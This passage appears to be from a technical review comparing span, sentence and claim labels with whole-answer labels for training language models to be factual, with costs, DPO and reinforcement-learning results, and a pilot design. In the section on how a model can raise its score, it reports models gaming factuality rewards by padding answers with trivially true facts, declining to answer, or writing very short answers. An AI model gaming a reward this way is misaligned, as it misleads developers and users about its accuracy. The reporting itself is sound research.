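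CH-Wang and colleagues report that collecting span marks took 9% more annotation time than collecting ordinary preferences. The corresponding increase in Elo is from 1465 to 1634. They instead pair the 9% with an increase from 1612 to 1634, but both of those models used span marks, one as full rewrites and the other as stepwise edits. The 22-point difference between those two models is well within the margin of error.

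None of these scores measures factual accuracy. Most of the listed reasons for disliking a passage, such as wordiness, repetition and a lack of depth, don't concern false statements or misused sources. The judges also compared whole answers. The results are good evidence that specific criticism can improve an answer's general quality, but a model could reach the same Elo by writing more clearly while making just as many errors.

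#### Corrections written by people

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected factual errors in a model's descriptions of images and its answers to questions about them. The 1,400 responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, close to answer A in both length and number of errors. Each original response and its correction formed a preference pair.

Yu and colleagues trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to the corrected words. It replaces the log probability of a response with

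$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in u} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p_i\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|$$

where $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the text before it. They set $\gamma$ to 5. In answer A, Mara marked seven of the 68 words. Counting words instead of tokens, those seven would carry 35/96 of the weight, or 36%, compared with 10% if every word counted equally.

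People then checked responses to 146 test prompts for errors. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Training | Responses with an error, of 146 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 109 |
| Existing question-and-answer data about images | 95 |
| The same data, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 |
| The same data, then corrections with extra weight on corrected words | 81 |

Half of the improvement came from the existing question-and-answer data, which contains no marked errors. The corrections removed 11 more faulty responses, and weighting the corrected words removed another three, which could easily be chance. The two responses in each pair already differ mainly where the annotator made a correction, so the small effect of weighting doesn't mean that error locations are worthless.

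The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations, covers only errors about which objects are present. The reduction across all errors is 26%, part of which is due to the question-and-answer data.

Yu and colleagues also compared corrections with response-level preferences by replacing their data with 2,200 human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, another project on image models. Training on 200 corrected responses gave about the same error rate as training on the rankings. The comparison did not control for cost or the number of examples. The labels also came from different sources, and the model being trained had written the responses that were corrected.

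At Wu and colleagues' rates, correcting an output takes six minutes and comparing a pair takes one, so the 200 corrections would take 20 hours and the 2,200 rankings about 37. Corrections would still save time, but their advantage would shrink from elevenfold in number of labels to less than twofold in hours.

Corrections collected for one model also seem less useful for another. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, a different image model, the share of responses with errors fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. When they fine-tuned their own finished model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger system, the share of its responses with errors rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, because it learned to describe more than it could reliably recognise. Correcting a model's own answers avoids this problem better than replacing them with much more detailed ones.

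### When coarse labels did better

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a case in which extra detail made a reward model worse. They used about 5,000 computer-generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict the overall rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as whether the image was distorted and whether it matched the objects in the prompt, and combined them into an overall score.

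The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better, both for the same number of training images and for the same assumed budget. Collins and colleagues assumed that each quality cost as much to label as an overall rating, so labelling 12 qualities cost 12 times as much. When people later compared images on eight of the qualities, those judgments took 186 seconds in total, about three and a half times the 53 seconds for an overall judgment, rather than the eight times this assumption implies. Changing the assumed cost wouldn't reverse the result, however, because the direct model also predicted better with the same number of training images.

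The detailed labels also came from AI systems, while the overall ratings came from people, so some detailed labels may not have matched human judgment. The test favoured the direct model because it measured how well each model predicted overall satisfaction, which the direct model learned without going through 12 simulated scores. Wu and colleagues' automatic score was biased towards detailed marks, since it used the reward model trained on them.

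When people compared the images that the two kinds of reward model ranked highly, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

Collins and colleagues then made an artificial rating that depended on exactly three qualities. Detailed labels for those three produced a better reward model than the overall rating did. Adding more qualities barely helped, and using only irrelevant ones made the model much worse.

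This second experiment is closer to the problem of factual errors, because a developer who wants accuracy knows what to label. Whether answer A contains an error follows from the verdicts on its 15 claims, just as the artificial rating followed from the three qualities. But human verdicts on claims contain mistakes, unlike the artificial labels, which were consistent by design. The detailed labels also described each image as a whole and didn't mark where its faults were, so they are more like separate ratings of an answer's accuracy, clarity and relevance than like spans.

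### Holding the budget equal

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal dollar budgets. They point out that earlier comparisons usually used equal numbers of examples, even though the prices differ greatly. Synthetic preferences achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. For general helpfulness, human preferences needed about a hundred times the budget to match them, and for summarization they didn't match them at any budget tested.

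These results show that the better kind of data to buy can depend on the budget. They don't show whether spans are better than response-level labels, because both kinds of data were preferences. Wu and colleagues tested span marks and preferences at only one level of spending, so their result might not hold for a developer with a tenth or ten times the budget.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that one widely used set of human preferences gave much worse results than another. The gap remained after they restricted the data to one domain and removed duplicates. A comparison like the one by Yu and colleagues, which used corrections from one project and rankings from another, may therefore partly reflect the quality of the annotation instead of the type of label.

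## Training results with automatic labels

When a model supplies the labels, researchers can train the same system several times, changing only how they use the labels. Labels that show which sentences or claims to change have generally helped. Scoring the whole answer on a finer scale has no clear advantage over marking it pass or fail.

### Sentence labels that change the loss

Gu and colleagues compared DPO with and without their mask, which drops wrong sentences from the preferred answer's loss and correct sentences from the rejected answer's. Both runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same 8,046 questions. Both also used ANAH-v2, a model trained to flag wrong sentences in answers to such questions, to label every sentence, and these labels determined which answers were paired. The mask reused the same labels, so it required no extra calls to ANAH-v2.

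The 177 test questions covered topics that were not in the training data. Gu and colleagues scored the answers with FActScore as well as ANAH-v2, because a model can learn to score well with its own labeller without becoming more accurate.

| Model | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | Wrong sentences (ANAH-v2) | Share correct (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
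| Plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO with the mask | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

On both measures, about two thirds of the improvement came from plain DPO and a third from the mask. The mask may have helped because plain DPO discourages even the true sentences in rejected answers. The model trained with plain DPO wrote slightly fewer correct sentences than the original model, and the model trained with the mask wrote 101 more than the plain DPO model. The effect was much smaller on FActScore, with 0.2 more supported facts and 0.4 fewer unsupported ones per answer.

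The plain run ranked answers by their share of correct sentences, so it does not test cheap whole-answer labels. A developer with only whole-answer preferences would have less accurate pairs and could not build a mask.

The mask's advantage is less certain on biographies, which were not in the training data. Gu and colleagues don't report biography results for plain DPO with ANAH-v2 labels, but they do for FactTune, an earlier method that runs plain DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore. The masked model scored 39.4%, FactTune 38.0% and the original model 30.3%. FactTune's biographies contained more supported facts, with an average of 15.9 each compared with 12.2 for the masked model. The two methods used different verifiers, so this comparison did not hold the number of verifier calls equal.

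The comparison with FactTune also shows how much the choice of labeller can matter. On the main test, plain DPO with ANAH-v2 labels beat FactTune by 11.6 points, more than the 9.1 points that the mask added. But ANAH-v2 also scored that test, so it was scoring a model trained on its own labels. By FActScore, changing the labeller added only 0.8 points, and the mask added 2.1.

#### More topics or more questions

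Gu and colleagues then reduced the training set in two ways, using fewer topics or fewer questions about each topic.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% (894 topics) | 69.0% (one question each) |
| 5,364 | 71.6% (1,788 topics) | 73.0% (two questions each) |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Covering more topics with the same number of questions, and so roughly the same number of verifier calls, gave better results. Only ANAH-v2 scored these runs. The finding may be less useful to a developer who pays human annotators, because they have to find new evidence for each new topic, which takes much of their time.

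The answers should also come from the model being trained. When another model wrote them, the score fell from 77.5% to 59.4%. When the model wrote the preferred answers using a reference document it would not have later, and the rejected ones without it, the score fell to 39.4%, below the original model's, even though the preferred answers were better.

### Claim scores for the whole answer

A reward calculated from claims may not identify which claims were wrong. In reinforcement learning with VeriScore, the verifier judges every claim, but training uses only the share that is supported. Suppose eight answers about Renn have an average share of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Answer A scores 13/15, so its advantage is +0.67, and training makes all 68 of its words more likely, including the wrong year, "1874". A pass-or-fail verdict would make the wrong year less likely, but also correct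 words such as "Huddersfield". Both rewards score the whole answer, so comparing them tests which way of scoring works better, but not whether marking individual errors helps.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, add up the claims instead of averaging them. Their model, also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lists its claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. In the last stage of training, a list of $N$ claims earns

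$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if VeriScore's verifier supports claim $k$ and 0 if it does not. The constant $\epsilon$ is a charge for each claim, which they set to 0.6. A true claim therefore earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. If $\epsilon$ were 1, true claims would earn nothing, and the model could do no better than list no claims. Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model too cautious and reduced the number of relevant facts it covered.

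The training also uses a mask, which keeps the reward from applying to the words that express confidence. The mask doesn't separate true claims from false ones. All the claims in a list share one advantage, so a false claim is still reinforced when the list scores well as a whole.

An earlier stage of their training does give feedback on particular claims. Another model raises the confidence attached to supported claims and lowers it for unsupported ones, without changing the claims themselves. DPO then trains the model on the original and corrected versions. The table shows the share of claims that were correct after each stage.

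| Stage | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on format and relevance | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| Then DPO on corrected confidence | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| Then the claim-based reward | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The corrected pairs produced most of the gain, and the claim-based reward added between 0.4 and 1.9 points. The corrected pairs contributed more partly because that stage came first. In a run that started instead with a claim-based reward, with an added term for accurate confidence, the model reached 83.9% on FactBench without the corrected pairs.

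The confidence scores give stronger evidence for locating feedback. Liu and Wang measured how often a correct claim received higher confidence than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. The rate was 0.605 before training. Reinforcement learning with one calibration score per answer left it at 0.602, while DPO on the corrected pairs raised it to 0.648. Reinforcement learning compares answers that contain different claims, so differences in their scores mostly reflect which claims they contain, whereas the corrected pairs differ only in confidence. Liu and Wang did not match the number of verifier calls between the methods, but reinforcement learning sampled 16 answers per prompt, so it probably had more claim verdicts to learn from.

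Liu and Wang's final model also did better than the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which was trained with a reward that combines the share of correct claims with detail and relevance. That earlier model scored 77.1% on FactBench and 47.1% on biographies. These figures come from the earlier paper, and the two projects used different numbers of verifier calls. Liu and Wang checked the claims that their model listed, whereas a separate program extracted the other model's claims. Neither training run used a single verdict per answer.

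### One verdict per answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their 0-or-1 reward for the whole answer with a claim-based reward, the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a model to compare the general quality of answers, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval, mathematics and programming.

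| Training | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, one verdict | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on verdicts did slightly better on long answers and avoided the large drop on AlpacaEval. Different models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the result doesn't just reflect a model learning to satisfy the verifier it was trained with. The gap on long answers was wider for the smaller Qwen3-4B, which got 37.7% of claims wrong after training on verdicts and 46.9% after training on VeriScore.

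However, Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps to limit the damage to general ability, while training on verdicts typically lasted 2,000. This makes the factuality comparison less fair to VeriScore, which might have closed the three-point gap on long answers with more steps. General quality had already clearly fallen by step 1,000, and longer training would probably have lowered the AlpacaEval score further.

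The runs also differed in how many verifier calls they needed. Each step used 16 prompts with eight answers each, so the verdict run needed 256,000 calls in 2,000 steps. If every answer had 15 claims and one call extracted them all, VeriScore would need 16 calls per answer, or about two million in 1,000 steps. That would be eight times as many calls for half as many answers. The verdict's lower cost strengthens its case for a developer with a fixed budget.

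The training method made more difference than the choice between VeriScore and verdicts as the reward. With VeriScore labels throughout, moving from DPO to reinforcement learning reduced the share of wrong claims by 12.8 points. Changing the reward from VeriScore to verdicts reduced it by another 3.1. The DPO run needed far less checking, because it checked eight answers per prompt once, before training. The improvement from reinforcement learning also depended on the reward, since a reward for general quality raised the share of wrong claims to 65.4%.

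The single-verdict reward has its largest lead on short questions, because the model learns to say "I don't know". That answer contradicts nothing, so it earns full credit. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of the total, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. A claim-based reward could also give credit for declining, so this lead isn't all due to using a single verdict.

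### A comparison by another team

*Only Say What You Know* uses both rewards as baselines for a different method, which makes it a useful check on Chen and colleagues' result. Its scores are averages over five sets of prompts requiring long answers.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | One verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
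| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards performed almost equally on every model, and neither improved the two smaller Qwen models much. The verdict reward no longer had the clear lead on Qwen3-4B that it had in the earlier experiment.

The tests measured different things, which may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues counted the share of claims that were wrong. Here the score is an F1. Its precision, $P$, is the share of claims that are supported, and its recall, $R$, compares the number of supported claims, $S$, with an expected number, $K$:

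$$R = \min(S/K,\, 1)$$

A model that avoids errors by writing less raises $P$ but may lower $R$. The F1 also comes from VeriScore, which could favour the model trained on VeriScore, but that model did not score higher. The comparison is between complete methods and does not hold the number of verifier calls equal. VeriScore checks each claim separately, so the single verdict is the better choice on cost when the two are equally accurate.

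The paper's proposed method makes more specific use of detailed labels. The models write out their reasoning before answering. VeriScore checks each step, and a program marks it as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then edits the final answer to remove or soften whatever depended on unreliable steps. The models learn by imitation to write both the marks and the edited answer.

Training on marked reasoning and edited answers raised Qwen3-14B's average score from 67.5 to 73.1, higher than with either reward baseline. The average was 68.0 when the model learned the marks but kept the original answers, and 69.7 when it learned the edited answers without marks in the reasoning. The labels helped most when they changed the answers. Verifier calls and other resources were not equal across the methods. Only this method had GPT-5 edit the answers, and it checked answers to a fixed set of 5,000 prompts,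 while the baselines checked new answers at every step.

### How a model can raise its score

The rewards also encourage different things besides accuracy. The next table shows each reward's score for four versions of answer A, with $K = 15$ for the F1.

| Version of answer A | Share of claims that are true | Sum, with 0.6 charged per claim | F1 | One verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.87 | 4.0 | 0.87 | 0 |
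| Five easy true claims added | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both errors deleted | 1 | 5.2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Cut to "Ada Renn was a British chemist" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1 |

Adding five easy claims raises all three claim-based scores without correcting anything. It raises the sum and the F1 more than deleting both errors does. The 0.6 deduction discourages guesses but not safe filler, such as the fact that Leeds is in England. Liu and Wang therefore also check relevance and give the whole list −1 if it fails that check.

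Padding a response does not improve its verdict while an error remains. But a model can gain by leaving out detail, because a six-word answer gets full marks under both the verdict and the share of true claims. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on VeriScore added irrelevant facts or fell back on general statements that were trivially true. They also found that a model trained on verdicts wrote very short answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

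In the main run with Qwen3-8B, training on the verdict mostly removed false claims. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The verdict does not reward correct claims, so keeping them depended on the drift penalty.

Chen and colleagues also tried three rewards that fall between VeriScore and their verdict. One gave full credit if at least half the claims were supported, and answer quality still fell. That reward would pass answer A as written, and an answer with seven true claims out of 15 could pass by adding one easy claim. Another measured the share of claims that no document contradicted, and the model learned to write true but less relevant statements. In the third, the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. Neither a 0-or-1 score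 nor a judgment of the whole answer was enough alone. The reward that worked combined them, giving credit only if the entire answer was free of contradictions.

### When every answer fails

A single verdict is least useful when a model makes many errors, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If each answer has $N$ claims and each claim is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of eight fails completely with probability

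$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)^8$$

| Share of claims that are false | All eight fail, 15 claims each | All eight fail, 30 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 14% |
| 2 in 15 | 37% | 90% |
| 30% | 96% | 100% |

A claim-based score would still rank these answers. A version of answer A with both the wrong year and the false medal claim would score 13/15, and one with only the wrong year would score 13/14. The model can therefore learn to drop the medal claim, whereas the whole-response verdict gives both versions 0.

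Chen and colleagues' training worked, although by this formula it hardly should have, because the original Qwen3-8B got 62% of its claims wrong on their long-answer tests. The verifier looked only for contradictions, however, so many unsupported claims passed. Errors also cluster in some answers, leaving others with none, and the training prompts may have been easier than the tests, which included many obscure subjects.

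The problem is worse than the formula suggests when the model repeats an error. If it always wrongly gives 1874 as Renn's year of birth, all eight answers fail, however good the rest of the text is. A developer could check a few hundred groups of answers before training. If every answer fails in most groups, it would be better to start with a claim-based score and switch to verdicts once more answers pass.

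### Verdicts in preference pairs

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, use whole-answer verdicts without reinforcement learning. Their method, F-DPO, starts from existing preference pairs, and GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer contains an error and the rejected one does not, F-DPO swaps them. It then minimises

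$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $m$ is how much more training has favoured the preferred answer than the rejected one, the difference $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ in the DPO formula given earlier. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer contains an error and 0 if the two verdicts match. In the main runs, $\lambda$ is 100.

The large $\lambda$ makes training push much harder on pairs with different verdicts. If $\beta$ were 0.1, an ordinary pair would lose nine tenths of its influence by the time $m$ reached about 29, while a pair with different verdicts would keep almost all of its influence.

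The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Original | Plain DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

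Plain DPO made five of the seven models less factual, which shows the risk of training on preferences from judges who may not have checked the facts. F-DPO beat plain DPO on every model, though Gemma-2-2B was still less factual than before training. The same model supplied the training labels and the test scores, which probably exaggerates the gains. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test with fixed answers, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

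F-DPO used more verifier calls than plain DPO, because it needs a verdict on both answers in every pair and plain DPO needs none. The results show that adding verdicts to preferences helps, but Chaduvula and colleagues did not compare verdicts with sentence or claim labels. Part of the gain comes from the $\lambda$ term, which pushes the model harder to separate the two answers in a pair. For Qwen3-8B, swapping the wrongly ordered pairs reduced the error rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the $\lambda$ term without swapping reduced it to 15.0%.

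A developer may not need all the labels. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 1.2% when trained on either all 45,000 pairs or half of them, and 5.0% when trained on a quarter.

Long answers cause the same problem for F-DPO as for the 0-or-1 reward. Answers A and B about Renn both contain errors, so they get the same verdict, and F-DPO treats them as an ordinary preference pair. About 10,000 of the 45,000 training pairs had errors in both answers. With 15 claims per answer and 2 in 15 false, 78% of pairs would have errors in both. Mask-DPO can still learn from such a pair because its labels identify which sentences to leave out.

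## Calculating which labels to buy

A developer should buy detailed labels when they improve the model more per dollar than response-level labels do:

$$\frac{g_d}{c_d} > \frac{g_r}{c_r}$$

Here $g_d$ is how much the trained model improves when the developer adds one more answer with detailed labels, and $c_d$ is the price of labelling that answer. Likewise, $g_r$ and $c_r$ are the gain and price for one more answer labelled as a whole. Both gains shrink as the dataset grows, so the rule applies to the next purchase and the developer has to check it again later.

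A buyer can calculate from prices alone how much more useful the detailed labels must be to justify their extra cost. At Niwa and colleagues' rates, a pass-or-fail verdict on an answer like A costs about $17 and a full set of claim verdicts costs $37.50, so the claim verdicts would have to help a little over twice as much per answer. If the model gets only 1% of its claims wrong, the pass-or-fail verdict costs $35, and the claim verdicts would have to help only 7% more. In CH-Wang and colleagues' timings, highlighting made a comparison take 9% longer, so the highlights would have to add 9% to its value.

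### Why the gain has to come from a pilot

The gain depends on the task and the budget, so a developer can't take it from somebody else's experiment. *Full or Weak annotations?* (Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar choice for images. Annotators could either name what an image contained or outline everything in it, which cost 12 times as much. The study compared ten fixed splits of the budget, with between 50% and 95% spent on outlines, and none was best on all four datasets. Spending 90% on outlines worked best for eye scans but did poorly for underwater photographs.

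The best split also depended on the budget. On a set of everyday photographs, spending 95% on outlines worked best with a small initial budget. That split still did well when the budget could buy 12,000 of the cheap labels, but it was below average beyond 25,000.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found the same kind of shift when they trained language models on accurate labels and on less accurate ones at a tenth of the price. When the budget could cover about 65 accurate labels, buying only cheap ones worked best. When it could cover 257, the best mix was nine cheap labels for every accurate one, which splits the money almost evenly. When it could cover 4,097, the cheap labels were no longer worth buying. These labels differed in accuracy rather than detail, but the same pattern could hold for response-level and detailed labels.

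The gain from detail can even be negative, as it was for Collins and colleagues' first image reward model.

### How much information a label carries

Before paying for a pilot, a developer can estimate how much information each kind of label contains. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A yes-or-no label contains less than one bit if the annotator sometimes errs or if one answer is much more common than the other.

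Suppose an annotator gives the wrong label with probability $e$, whatever the true answer is. Two such annotators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

$$d = 2e(1-e), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

If a share $p$ of items are truly wrong, one label carries

$$I = H\big(p(1-e)+(1-p)e\big) - H(e), \qquad H(x) = -x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

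bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the label is, and the second subtracts the part of this that comes from the annotator's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues' workers agreed on 92% of sentences, so $d$ is 0.08 and $e$ is about 0.04. With 32% of sentences wrong, a sentence label carries 0.67 bits. CH-Wang and colleagues' kappa of 0.47 for preferences implies that two annotators disagree on 26.5% of pairs if each response is equally likely to win. $e$ is then about 0.16, and a preference carries 0.37 bits.

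The next table applies these figures to the labels that Wu and colleagues bought at $1.65 per question for either task.

| | Factuality marks on one output | Preferences among four outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Usable labels per question | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Bits per label | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Bits per question | 1.2 | 2.0 at most |
| Bits per dollar | 0.7 | 1.2 at most |

The preference total is a maximum because the pairs share outputs. If all 24 rankings of the four outputs are equally likely, this overlap removes about a tenth of the information, leaving 1.8 bits, which still puts preferences ahead.

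Yet the models trained on marks made fewer factual errors than the models trained on preferences. This may be partly because the table leaves out most of what the marks recorded. The same $1.65 also bought marks for missing information and about 5.4 relevance labels per output, which carry another 3.0 bits by the same method. In addition, the preferences were about overall quality, so some of their 2.0 bits had nothing to do with accuracy.

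The result also depends heavily on response length. If a response had 15 sentences, all with usable labels, the marks would carry 10 bits, while the preferences would still carry 2.0. Both tasks would cost more, but the annotator comparing four outputs would have more extra text to read, so the price ratio probably wouldn't favour preferences. At equal prices, marks overtake preferences at three usable sentences.

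These estimates rest on doubtful assumptions. They assume that annotators make independent mistakes and are as likely to miss an error as to mark a correct sentence, but in practice annotators tend to overlook the same things. They also treat the sentences in an answer as independent, but real errors cluster, so 15 labels carry somewhat less than 15 times the information in one. The two error rates they use come from different annotators, texts and questions.

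The most important assumption is that a bit is equally useful wherever it comes from. This can fail because a model may learn nothing from a mark on a sentence it would never write again, and a training method may use only part of the information in a label. The estimate is good for spotting a large difference, such as 10 bits against 2, but not for choosing between labels with similar estimates.

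### What changes the choice

Answer A is a convenient starting point because two of its six sentences are wrong, which is close to the 32% above. At equal prices, marks on an answer like A would carry 4.0 bits, and preferences among four such answers would carry 2.0 bits. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Marks, bits | Preferences, bits |
|---|---|---|
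| Starting point | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Two sentences instead of six | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 15 sentences | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% of sentences wrong instead of 32% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1% of sentences wrong | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Agreement on sentences 75% instead of 92% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Kappa for preferences 0.8 instead of 0.47 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Answer length and error rate can each change whether span marks or preference labels are the better purchase. Preference labels are better when fewer than about 10% of sentences are wrong in six-sentence answers, or about 3.5% in 15-sentence answers. Disagreement between annotators matters less than its prominence in arguments about span labels suggests. Marks remain slightly better even if agreement on sentences falls a lot or agreement on preferences rises a lot.

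However, the rows for low error rates overstate how much preferences reveal about accuracy, because people can still prefer one answer when neither contains an error. If annotators judged only accuracy, and guessed when two answers had the same number of wrong sentences, each preference would carry $0.37s$ bits, where $s$ is the share of pairs in which the numbers differ. With 5% of sentences wrong, the numbers differ in about 40% of pairs of six-sentence answers, and preferences carry 0.8 bits per question against 1.1 for marks. With 1% wrong, they differ in 11% of pairs, and both kinds of label carry about 0.2 bits. Accuracy labels of every kind are therefore poor value when the model makes few errors.

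The cost of checking evidence changes which labels to buy only if the annotators who give preferences skip that check. Checking answer A costs $37.50 and yields 4.0 bits, or 0.11 bits per dollar. Checking four such answers before comparing them costs $150 and yields 2.0 bits, or about 0.01 bits per dollar.

Unchecked preferences are much cheaper. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) says a human preference costs 10 to 70 cents and takes between ten seconds and five minutes. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of 67 cents. At 0.37 bits each, preferences costing 10 to 70 cents would give 0.5 to 3.7 bits per dollar, which is 5 to 35 times as many as the checked marks give. Annotators who take ten seconds probably agree less than those who took seven minutes in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, but lower agreement alone wouldn't account for the whole difference.

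By this measure, the developer should buy quick preferences. But if nobody checked the evidence, most of those bits describe which answer someone liked rather than which was more accurate. Model labels can have the same problem. *Balancing the Budget* reports a cost of 0.11 cents for a GPT-4o preference, a hundredth of the estimated cost of checking answer A's claims with FActScore. The claim labels could still be the better purchase if the model giving preferences doesn't look anything up.

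### More answers or second opinions

After choosing a kind of label, a developer must decide whether to label more answers or label the same ones again. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar concluded in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) that labelling many examples once each is better if annotators are accurate enough. Their method estimates each annotator's accuracy from how often they disagree with the trained model, so it needs many labels from each annotator but doesn't need any example to be labelled twice. It also assumes that new unlabelled examples are almost free.

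A second label adds less than the first because it partly repeats it. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured this by predicting how one annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue. They first gave the predictor one other annotator's label, then two. On three datasets, the second label improved the prediction 32% to 38% as much as the first. People can reasonably differ about emotions, so these figures may not apply to factual errors, but the same calculation works for both.

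With the error rates above, a second label on the same item carries the following information.

| Label | First label, bits | Second label on the same item, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Sentence, 32% wrong | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Sentence, 1% wrong | 0.040 | 0.027 |

When errors are common and annotators agree, a second verdict on a sentence is worth about a fifth of a verdict on a new one. If a new verdict takes three minutes, a second verdict would have to take less than 40 seconds to be the better use of time. The second annotator could work that fast by reading only the passage that the first one saved, but would then miss any error caused by a bad source.

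Second opinions are worth relatively more when errors are rare, because most of the first annotator's marks are then false alarms. When 1% of sentences are wrong, the annotator in this example marks about 5% of all sentences. Sending only those sentences to a second person provides more than 90% of the information that relabelling everything would.

Evidence from image annotation gives some support for buying a moderate number of repeat labels. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), annotators drew boxes around objects, which involves choosing boundaries, as marking spans does. Labelling some images more than once did no harm on a limited budget, but it helped only with training methods designed for several annotators. A developer who plans to take a simple vote has less reason to buy repeat labels.

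If each answer gets one label, the budget can go towards more prompts or more answers to each prompt. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a search system trained on a fixed number of relevance labels gave better top results when the labels covered more queries, with one relevant passage each, than when they covered fewer queries in more depth. Gu and colleagues found the same advantage in covering more topics.

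The cost of gathering evidence, however, favours labelling more answers per topic, since an annotator who has already read about Renn can check a second answer about her faster. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a rule for a similar problem in computing, where a model has to process a prompt once before it writes any answers to it. The best number of answers per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio between the compute needed to process the prompt and the compute needed to write one answer. If that ratio rises eightfold, the best number rises fourfold. The theory isn't about annotators, but it suggests labelling more answers per topic when evidence costs more, though the number should grow more slowly than the cost.

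### A pilot

The pilot needs three arms with equal budgets: one trained on response-level labels, one on detailed labels and one on both. Each budget should include the time spent finding evidence, training annotators and settling disputes. The developer should record how long each label takes instead of assuming a standard price. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with similar predicted scores made better training data than pairs with very different ones. However, it counted every pair as equally expensive, though people may well take longer to judge pairs with similar scores.

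All arms should draw from the same list of prompts. The developer can put the list in one random order and have the annotators in each arm work down it until that arm's budget runs out. This keeps the topics comparable while letting equal budgets cover more prompts in the arm with cheaper labels. Different annotators should label the same answer in different arms, since someone who has already checked an answer will judge it faster the second time.

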